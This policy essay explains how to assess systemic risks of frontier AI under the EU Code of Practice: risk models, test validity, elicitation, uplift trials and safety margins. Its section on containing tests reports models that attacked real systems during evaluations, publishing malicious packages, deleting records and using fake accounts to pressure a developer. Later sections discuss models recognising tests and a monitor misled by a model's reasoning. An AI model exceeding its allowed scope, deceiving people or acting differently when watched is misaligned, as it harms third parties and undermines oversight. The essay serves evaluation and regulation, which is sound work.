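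The company should start with the success rate, which is also the input that testing can narrow most. If a more realistic test, perhaps an uplift study that compares people working with and without Heron, narrows the estimate for the first step to between 30% and 40%, the added harm at 600 attempts is €50 million to €80 million. That range is less than a third as wide as the previous one. More testing of Heron would then help little, because the largest remaining uncertainty is the number of attempts, which depends on what criminals decide to do. Police records and monitoring after release can narrow it. At the Signatory Taskforce's meeting of 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could complement tests before release, according to CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Hospital accounts and insurance claims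 can inform the estimate of the cost per success.

An average also doesn't show how severe the worst cases could be. Eight attacks that cost €5 million each cost as much in total as one €40 million attack that shuts every hospital in a region, but a government would probably fear the single large attack far more. A provider that reports only the average should at least add the probability that harm exceeds some large amount.

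### Published risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), published by the French non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed attempt to do this in practice. It presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. The researchers first estimated these values for a world without useful AI, then estimated how they would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve a given task from one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

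Human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part, and asked each participant for about 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

The best AI models of late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and none of the four inputs was consistently the main cause of the increase. The expected harm fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The team thinks it fell partly because the simulated experts believed AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded the most expensive outcomes. The second reason is a flaw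 in the method, so the apparent fall deserves little weight.

Human and simulated experts both estimated one scenario, which gives some idea of how far to trust the simulated ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times as large. The biggest increase in any scenario was for phishing, which depends mainly on deceiving people. Neither benchmark measures that skill, so a simulated expert had to extrapolate from hacking tasks. All nine models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defences don't improve in response. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

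The risk models also become outdated quickly. They include a setting for a hypothetical AI that can solve every task on the benchmarks, where the estimated harm is much higher. On one of those benchmarks, Cybench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks in autumn 2025. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), so AI had nearly reached the hypothetical level on that benchmark within a year.

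Anterola and colleagues use the same kind of multiplication to compare companies' safety thresholds. Their evidence of capability comes from a test in which a model must complete a 32-step attack to take over a simulated corporate network. No model released before 2026 had completed it, but GPT-5.5 did so on 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview on 6 of 10. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and include a factor for how freely people can access the model. To keep the added harm from a model at Mythos Preview's level below $1 billion a year, access would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under open public access. This implies that open access would add roughly $67 billion in harm a year.

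They set the attack volumes, success probabilities and access factors themselves, without convening an expert panel, and say so. Their lowest proposed threshold applies as soon as a model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. It doesn't depend on the dollar figure, so it would stand even if the harm estimates changed. They tried the same approach for biological risk but concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number.

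Other work has examined single parts of a pathway. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rodriguez and others that drew on more than 12,000 real cyber incidents involving AI. The study looked for steps that take up at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, and measured how much AI reduced the resources those steps required. In biology, Righetti and Halstead have estimated how much more likely a deliberately caused epidemic would become if AI enabled an extra 10% of science undergraduates to make a dangerous virus. This kind of estimate suits regulators because it establishes in advance what a given test result would imply for harm.

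### Manipulation, the hard case

It is much harder to tell whether manipulation has worked than whether a break-in has, because people also change their minds after honest argument. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) list economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy and autonomy harms from AI persuasion. These have no common unit, so nobody has a good way to add the harm of a lost pension to that of a distorted election.

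The best evidence on the middle of the pathway comes from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side. In some conversations the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, while in others they gave it only a hidden goal. Participants then rated their belief again and chose whether to act on it. In one task, that choice involved real money.

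The model could manipulate people when told to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour. But the frequency of manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict whether people changed their minds. A provider that counts manipulative phrases in transcripts is therefore measuring how often the model uses such tactics, and still needs a separate estimate of how many people it sways. Results also differed between subjects and between the three countries studied, none of which is in the EU. For ethical reasons the experiments could only involve mild harm, so they don't show what a model could do to someone over months of conversation.

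In March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce discussed sorting manipulation scenarios by how people are exposed. This seems a good place to start, because the route of exposure largely determines how many people a scenario reaches and who can count them. In one scenario, users ask a provider's chatbot about an election. The provider can count those conversations itself, and an experiment like Google DeepMind's roughly fits the situation. In a second, a campaign uses the model to write posts that voters see on social media. The voters never talk to the model, and the platform holds the figures on how many people saw the posts. In a third, someone targets a minister with tailored messages. Only one person is exposed, so an average over thousands of participants is of little use.

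Some steps in the pathway can be quantified. In a hypothetical case, 2 million people discuss an election with a chatbot and 0.5% of them change their vote in the same direction. That shifts 10,000 votes, which would not affect the outcome of a landslide but could decide a close race. The provider can estimate how many people have these conversations and can test, to some extent, how many change their vote. It would be better to describe the final harm in words than to invent a monetary value for an election.

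### The objection that it is all guesswork

Sceptics have plenty of evidence that experts' probabilities are unreliable. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when 1,321 AI researchers estimated this risk, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Nobody can check such figures step by step, because the questions leave out the steps between AI and catastrophe.

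Dividing the question into steps helps, but some guesswork remains. In SaferAI's panel, one expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. A company that wants to launch also has an incentive to choose low estimates. In the hospital example, it can choose a success rate of 2.5% instead of 6% and cut the estimated added harm to a quarter without telling an obvious lie. The resulting number looks more scientific than the word "moderate".

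The usual reply is that the company makes the guess anyway. If it launches Heron without any calculation, it still acts as if the added harm were tolerable, which assumes something about how many gangs will try and how often they will succeed. If it writes down 600 attempts, a police analyst can object that the figure should be 2,000. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction of "significantly" more harm is hard to prove wrong, while a predicted tenfold increase that never appears would prompt a review. To test whether reviewers check the numbers, they secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, though it comes from only one reviewer.

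Predictions can be hard to check against reality. The $500 billion estimate of annual cybercrime has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so even an extra $67 billion a year might not be detectable.

The reply is a good argument for writing the guesses down, but multiplying them doesn't produce a measurement. There are enough records of cyberattacks for a range in euros to be informative. There may not be enough for biological weapons, and Murray and colleagues note that loss-of-control scenarios have no AI-free baseline for comparison. A regulator that insisted on euro figures for these last two risks would learn little from them.

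Agreement between estimates is also weak evidence of their accuracy if AI models produced them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* found that the models' answers clustered around 10%, while the researchers' answers varied five times as much. Providers will be tempted to use simulated experts because they are cheap, but a narrow range of estimates from them may only mean that the models resemble each other.

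### What guidance should fix

Guidance should first define a minimum set of scenarios for each specified risk. SaferAI's categories of attacker, target and method gave 560 combinations, which the team cut to a handful by asking which were realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI. If each provider chooses its own scenarios, the AI Office won't be able to compare their assessments. For cyber offence, the minimum might include an unskilled attacker attacking a small target and a skilled group attacking a hospital or power company. For manipulation, it might include one scenario for each route of exposure. Providers should still have to add their own scenarios, because a fixed list can't include attacks that nobody had thought of when it was written.

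The provider should also state the assumptions behind each risk model. The important ones are the baseline and its date, whether attackers have bypassed the AI model's safeguards, whether defenders respond, and whether the steps in the pathway are independent. Where experts supplied a number, the provider should state how many experts there were, how much their answers differed, and whether they were people or AI models.

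The third requirement is that every test be linked to a step, and the Code doesn't supply these links. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of whether benchmarks cover the Code's risks, found no explicit mapping from the four specified risks to particular capabilities and propensities, so it had to create its own pathways. A provider could meet the requirement with a table like the one for the hospital attack, with one row per step and the evidence beside each figure. The rows without a test are often the most useful to a regulator. For example, the company assumed without a test that Heron doesn't help a gang spread through the network. If Heron raises the success rate of that step from 50% to 70%, the success rate of the whole attack rises from 3.5% to 4.9%, and the added harm at 600 attempts rises from €65 million to €107 million.

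## When test results count as evidence

The company estimates that Heron raises a gang's chance of getting into a hospital network to 35%. That estimate is based partly on a test in which Heron broke into a simulated network on 6 of 40 attempts. Before relying on that score, a regulator has to work out how much of it is due to Heron and how much to the way the company ran the test.

Measure 3.2 of the Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" model evaluations for each systemic risk. These must include some open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody predicted. The quality standard in Appendix 3 applies to the full assessment before launch and any repeat of it. The lighter tests that a provider runs between full assessments need not meet this standard, so a Model Report should state which kind of test produced each figure.

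### Three ways for a test to fail

The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed these three for the EU, along with portability, which means another organisation can easily run the test on its own computers.

A test has *internal validity* if its results are accurate for the setting in which it took place and don't come from flaws in the method. Suppose a company asks a model 200 questions about dangerous pathogens, once each, and reports that the score is two points lower than the previous model's. The drop may not reflect any real difference between the models. Paskov and colleagues cite research in which rewording the questions changed scores substantially, and a case in which ten runs of the same science test, with identical wording, gave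 noisy results. The Code's suggestions for showing internal validity include large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, keeping test questions out of the training data, and reading what the model did on individual attempts.

*External validity* means that the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Meta's safety tests of Llama 3 lacked it, according to Paskov and colleagues. Meta measured how often the model agreed to produce harmful content, but didn't account for users removing the safeguards, which they can do cheaply with some further training. The results may have been accurate for the version Meta tested, but a malicious user would run a different one. The Code suggests that providers document how the test environment differs from the real world. This takes about a page, and is probably the most useful page for a regulator trying to fit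 a score into a risk model.

*Reproducibility* means that someone else who uses the same inputs, code and conditions gets consistent results. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in which the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues report 6 of 10 for the same model on what appears to be the same attack. The two figures needn't conflict, because with ten runs each, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time. But the model version, its tools or its computing budget may also have changed, and nobody can tell from the two fractions alone which explanation is right. To make results reproducible, the Code suggests giving the AI Office the test data, the code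 and a description of how the testers elicited the model's abilities.

Tests that are easy to repeat are often less realistic. Anyone can repeat a multiple-choice test in an afternoon, but a good score is only weak evidence that a model could help someone produce a pathogen. A laboratory experiment with human participants is much closer to the real danger, but hardly anyone can afford to repeat it.

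### What each kind of test can show

The Code names several methods without ranking them. Five matter most in practice:

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | The model knows something that an attacker needs | Whether anyone could act on the answers | Experts' time to write the questions, then very little |
| Task-based tests | The model can do one piece of the work, such as exploiting a software flaw | Whether it can join the pieces into an attack | Building and checking the tasks |
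| Expert red-teaming | A particular failure exists, even one that nobody had listed | How common the failure is | Days or weeks of scarce specialists' time |
| Uplift studies | People do better, or don't, with the model's help | What other people or later models could do | Months of work with many participants |
| Simulated environments | The model can carry out a long attack by itself | Whether the attack would work against real defenders | Months of building, then a modest sum per run |

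In red-teaming, specialists attack the model however they like, so it is the best of the five at finding unexpected problems and the worst at estimating how often problems occur. If a red team finds nothing, that result depends heavily on who was on the team, how long they had and how much access they got. Paskov and colleagues want providers to document all three.

A model's performance on single tasks can differ greatly from its performance on whole attacks. Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, each of which tests a specific skill in isolation. On the 32-step network attack, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours, it finished 22 steps on average. It failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. That failure is almost no evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment, because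 the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network.

Task-based tests can be quite realistic. The security company Irregular, for example, tests models against real, widely used systems with their defences in place. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model solved 86 of 226 such challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cheap tests are better at ruling out a danger than at establishing one. If a model can't answer basic questions about a step, even after testers have tried hard to get answers, it probably can't guide anyone through that step, and the provider doesn't need to pay for more realistic tests. If the model answers them all, the provider has learned only that a more realistic test is needed. This suggests running the question sets first and keeping uplift studies and simulations for the steps where the question sets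 don't rule out a danger.

### Elicitation

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, and the score alone doesn't show which. For example, the model may have refused to help, a software bug may have broken one of its tools, or the testers may have stopped it too early.

Elicitation means removing these obstacles. Testers give the model more computing power and better tools, write better instructions, or train it further on the kind of task being tested. They also build *scaffolding*, software around the model that feeds it information, runs its commands and keeps it working towards the goal.

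Suppose Heron's testers stopped each attempt after an hour. They then allow six hours, fix a tool that kept crashing, and repeat the 40 attempts. Heron now gets in on 14 of them, so its score rises from 15% to 35%, well above the 20% threshold for the upper risk tier, although Heron itself has not changed. The first test understated the risk, and criminals with more time than the testers allowed could have discovered this before the regulator did.

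Token limits also constrain published results. AISI capped each network attack at 100 million tokens of text, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it reached the cap. Its score is therefore a minimum, and AISI expects the model to do better with a higher cap.

Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match both the attackers in the risk scenario and the tools and scaffolding the model will have in expected products. Appendix 3.4 requires testers to have suitable access, including where appropriate to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. It also says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That is a month's work for one team, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available, so matching today's attackers is a fairly undemanding standard.

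Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate of whichever scaffold performs best. This seems the right choice, since attackers will also use whatever works best. Reporting the best result inflates the score slightly when luck helps decide which scaffold comes first, but testers can correct for that by running that scaffold again.

Uneven elicitation can also distort comparisons. A provider that wants its new model to look only slightly more dangerous than an older one can spend a month eliciting the older model and a week on the new one. The Decoder reports that AISI's comparison of open and closed models may slightly understate what the open models can do, because nobody had tuned those models for the evaluation. Guidance should require equal elicitation effort on both models whenever a provider relies on the difference between them.

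A regulator could also ask for a record of what the testers tried and how the score changed each time. The testers have probably come close to what the model can do if their last three improvements barely changed the score, but they stopped too soon if the last one doubled it.

These tests measure the model without its safeguards. When a provider's case depends on those safeguards, Appendix 3.3 requires evaluations of them too, including under deliberate attack. A single test of the finished product can't replace separate tests of the model and its safeguards, because a low score might come from weak abilities or from strong refusals, and refusals can stop working once someone publishes a way around them.

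### The arithmetic of failed attempts

Suppose the company tests Heron 50 times against a harder network and it never gets in. These results don't show that Heron is incapable of getting in.

If the true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of no successes in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 50 runs, the bound is 5.8%. A model that succeeds almost 6% of the time would still fail all 50 attempts in about one series out of twenty.

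| Runs without a success | Highest true rate still plausible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of runs.

Whether 5.8% is reassuring depends on how often attackers can try. A gang that makes 50 attempts at that rate has a 95% chance of getting in at least once. At a rate of 1%, the chance is still about 40%. If criminals can repeat an attack cheaply, the provider should base the number of test runs on how many attempts the scenario allows, rather than picking a round number such as 50.

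Developers can rarely justify running too few tests on the grounds of cost. According to The Decoder, one 100-million-token run on an AISI network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $85 each, 300 runs would cost about $25,500, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that they resemble the situation of interest. Three hundred runs against one simulated hospital put a bound on Heron's success rate at that hospital. Ten runs against each of thirty simulated hospitals would provide better evidence about hospitals in general. They would cost about the same to run, but the simulations would cost much more to build.

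Scores above zero are uncertain too. Heron's 6 successes in 40 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 30%, a range that includes the 20% threshold between risk tiers. Because a score is hard to use without its range, guidance should require providers to report both, along with the number of runs.

### A biology trial with a null result

Experiments with people have the same problem and cost more. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. All participants first had four hours of training in using AI models. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they could attend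 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks, using harmless materials, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that was not statistically significant.

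This result is only weak evidence that the models didn't help. The ratio between the two success rates had a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about as compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters as with AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

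The other results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is more informative than the headline result, but it deserves some extra suspicion because they designed the analysis after seeing how the trial went.

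Tests on a computer gave much more alarming results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Both findings can be true, because participants in the laboratory had to recognise wrong advice, choose the right materials and use their hands. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Elicitation was probably a problem too, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models.

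The null result is limited evidence about later models. Participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 available only in the trial's last few weeks. All of these models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with better tools built around the models. They also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so the trial didn't measure how many beginners could carry out a whole project alone.

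Results in computer security show how quickly such findings can go out of date. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking challenges that both beginners and technical users found very difficult, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. Users with no security expertise can now solve all of them in under an hour if they can install Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. Findings in biology may well go out of date more slowly, because an agent can't yet do a beginner's pipetting. But a provider that cites the Hong trial in a report on a 2026 model has to explain why a result about different models applies to that one.

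Repeating the trial for every release isn't practical, since the participants alone spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. A reasonable compromise would be to run such a trial every year or two and use less time-consuming tests in between to judge whether new models are much more capable than those in the last trial.

### A simulated network with a very clear result

AISI's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, was much harder to solve by chance. Its predecessor, which Mythos Preview had solved in April, represented a small, weakly defended company. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new network has stronger security controls and no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and that the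 UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving out such a run is fair only if the fault had nothing to do with the model's performance. Here the choice hardly matters, because counting the run as a failure would still give 11 successes out of 12, which would support the same conclusion.

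The arithmetic for null results also applies to successes. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at the same 95% confidence level. More runs would add little, and the remaining doubts are about the test conditions.

One of these was a setup error that gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. AISI therefore measured success on a somewhat easier problem than it had intended. This flaw in internal validity means the scores may be too high for the network as designed. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed every time, the finding that the newer models are far more capable holds despite the error. AISI disclosed the mistake, which at least lets readers allow for it. Guidance should require providers to disclose such errors and, where they can, rerun the affected tests.

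Nobody was monitoring or defending the simulated network, which limits how far the results apply to real ones. The median run took 15 hours, which would give an alert security team plenty of time to notice an intruder and shut it out. The test therefore can't show how often the models would succeed against a company that actively defends itself. The simulation may be more realistic for organisations that have nobody monitoring their networks at night.

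AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That is the right way to measure capability, but the results don't show what an ordinary user of the public version could do. OpenAI would need separate evidence that the safeguards work.

Even with these limits, the result would change a risk model. If a model can compromise an entire hardened network by itself, its provider could hardly assume, as the company behind Heron did, that the model doesn't help a gang spread through a network after breaking in.

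AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer. Now that two models solve it every time, testers can no longer use success rates on it to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. They can still use time and cost, at least for a while, since the newer model's figures for both were well under half the older model's. Testers can record both from the start with almost no extra effort.

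### Keeping tests away from real systems

To elicit a model's capabilities properly, testers have to give it powerful tools, remove its safeguards and tell it to attack a target. Testing this way can itself cause harm. In 2026, models attacked real organisations during tests.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents across seven test runs. Each time, the testers asked a Claude model to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with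 the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

AISI had a separate incident with Mythos 5. It had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice in cyber tests at the time but no longer is. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

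The Code pushes providers towards exactly this kind of test, but Appendix 3 has little to say about containing it. Appendix 3.4 does call for security measures when testers get deeper access, but the danger it mentions is to the security of the model. Guidance should add the danger that the model poses to everyone else, and the incidents suggest what it should cover:

- **Checking isolation before each series of runs.** A statement in the model's instructions that it has no internet access isn't a control. AISI had AI agents probe one of its own test environments and found a way for them to reach other users' data, for less than £1,000 in model use.
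- **Naming one party responsible for isolation.** A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.
- **Telling the model which systems are in scope.** None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did so.
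- **Watching runs while they happen.** These runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic first looked through 141,006 runs after the fact and found three incidents. It missed the fourth, which dated from January, until August.

Isolation makes a test less realistic, because real attackers use the internet constantly. Testers can recover some of that realism by copying useful websites and software into the closed environment. Isolation seems worth the realism that is still lost, and any remaining gaps belong on the page that lists how the test differs from the real world.

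### When the model recognises the test

During its incident, Claude Mythos 5 was on the real internet but repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Assessors usually worry about the reverse, that a model will recognise a test and behave better, or perform worse, than it would outside the test. The Code counts detecting an evaluation and underperforming as a form of deception, and requires testers to minimise this risk.

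When a model recognises that it is being tested, some conclusions are affected more than others. Success at a dangerous task shows that the model has the ability, whether or not it recognised the test, but failure could be due to recognition as well as inability. Recognition affects tests of propensity most, because they are meant to show how the model behaves when the consequences are real, and a model that has recognised the test may believe that they aren't. It might then behave better than in real use because it expects someone to be checking, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

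Running more tests doesn't solve this problem. If a model behaves well in 300 tests that it can recognise as tests, the 1% bound applies only to situations that it recognises as tests.

Anthropic encountered this difficulty when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models caused harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic also investigated why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in AISI's own incident, and they disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. A regulator could not tell which explanation is right from the drop in the rate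 alone.

Testers can learn something by varying the clues about whether a situation is real. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original incident and made it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Such results are more useful than a single figure for how often the behaviour occurs, because they show whether it depends on what the model takes to be real.

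The model's written reasoning is limited evidence of what it believed. In July Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed those targets were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote. One of Anthropic's automated monitors made the same mistake when it relied on Mythos 5's reasoning to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

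Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. It has since added one and thinks other gaps probably remain. According to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026), AISI published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps that appear as developers train and evaluate frontier models.

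When a conclusion depends on a model behaving well, the AI Office could ask how often the model's reasoning mentioned being tested, whether the model behaved differently on those runs, and what happened when the testers changed the clues that suggested a test. A provider that can't answer these questions has measured only how its model behaves in tests, and should describe the result that way.

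## Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

After the tests, the company has to decide whether to launch Heron. Measure 4.2 of the Code allows the company to launch the model, develop it further or use it internally only if the company has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If the company can foresee that an acceptable risk will soon stop being acceptable, it has to act before going ahead.

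A *risk estimate* describes how much harm to expect, such as the €65 million a year that Heron might add to the cost of hospital attacks. A *risk tier* is a level that a model can reach, such as breaking into the simulated hospital on at least 20% of attempts. An *acceptance criterion* is a rule for making a decision based on these, such as the company's rule that a model in the upper tier can't launch without certain safeguards.

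A company can estimate a risk and assign a tier without connecting the two. Because the Code allows tiers based on capability alone, the company could calculate the €65 million, put it in an annex and decide entirely on the 20%. But Measure 4.1 requires the decision to take the risk analysis into account. The company must also justify how its tiers keep each risk, and all the risks together, at an acceptable level. A regulator can test whether the analysis affected the decision by asking which estimate would have changed it.

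### What each kind of estimate hides

Measure 3.4 lets the provider express its risk estimate in any adequate format, such as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. A score such as "moderate" is the least informative of these because it merges probability and severity. It could mean frequent small losses or a slim chance of disaster, and two companies can use the word for quite different amounts of harm.

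A matrix rates probability and severity separately but puts each into a band. Suppose "unlikely" means 1% to 10% a year and "high impact" means €10 million to €1 billion. The expected harm in that cell ranges from €100,000 to €100 million a year, a thousandfold difference. Matrices also give companies an incentive to split up their risks. Ten independent scenarios with an 8% chance each per year would all count as unlikely, yet the chance that at least one happens in a given year is 57%. The Code's requirement to judge the overall risk should address this if someone combines the scenarios.

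A probability distribution shows the whole range of outcomes, including the rare and very bad ones, but not the assumptions behind it. A reader can't tell from a curve of Heron's added harm how much the curve depends on the guess about how often gangs will attack.

Guidance could let providers choose any format as long as they define their words and bands numerically where the evidence supports it, and list the two or three assumptions that most affect the result. For biological weapons, the definitions may have to be verbal, but the provider can still describe what kind of event "severe" refers to.

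### Tiers and the safety margin

According to the text Zacherl reproduces, a provider must define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, so that the provider always has a plan for a more dangerous model than the one it has built. Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks, but a provider can use different criteria for other systemic risks if tiers don't suit them.

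Heron's 20% is clearly "measurable", but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how hard it is to define a measurable threshold for biology. Its upper threshold, CB-2, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. This definition describes the danger well but doesn't specify a test, and Anthropic says it can't yet give detailed advance notice of which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The policy is voluntary and Anthropic handles legal duties in separate documents, so this wording doesn't settle whether the company meets Measure 4.1. But a regulator should expect to see similar definitions, and should ask what evidence would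 show that a model has crossed the threshold.

The provider then has to add a safety margin, which must allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- **The sources of risk may change.** The model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance when customers connect it to better tools.
- **The assessment may be wrong.** Testers may have failed to bring out the model's full abilities, and similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
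- **The safeguards may fail.** Attackers may get around them or switch them off, or the model itself may undermine them.

Heron's company puts any model that scores above 10% in the upper tier, half the nominal 20% line. Suppose its records show that better tests usually raise a model's score by half, and that new tools raise it by another 40% in the six months after launch. Together these multiply the score by 2.1, so a model at 9.5% today could reach 20% within six months, and the 10% line looks about right. But better testing raised Heron's own score from 15% to 35%, a factor of 2.3. If new tools then added the same 40%, the line should be at about 6%. This arithmetic is crude, but it gives a regulator specific figures to dispute. It only works if the company keeps a record of how wrong its earlier assessments were.

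Neither version of the line accounts for the chance that safeguards fail, because the test measures Heron without them. That chance needs its own margin. If the company's case depends on its monitoring stopping 95% of attackers, the company might require 98% in testing. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Anthropic chose a wider margin for the misuse filters on Claude Fable 5.1, a model with strong cyber capabilities, so the filters also block some harmless requests.

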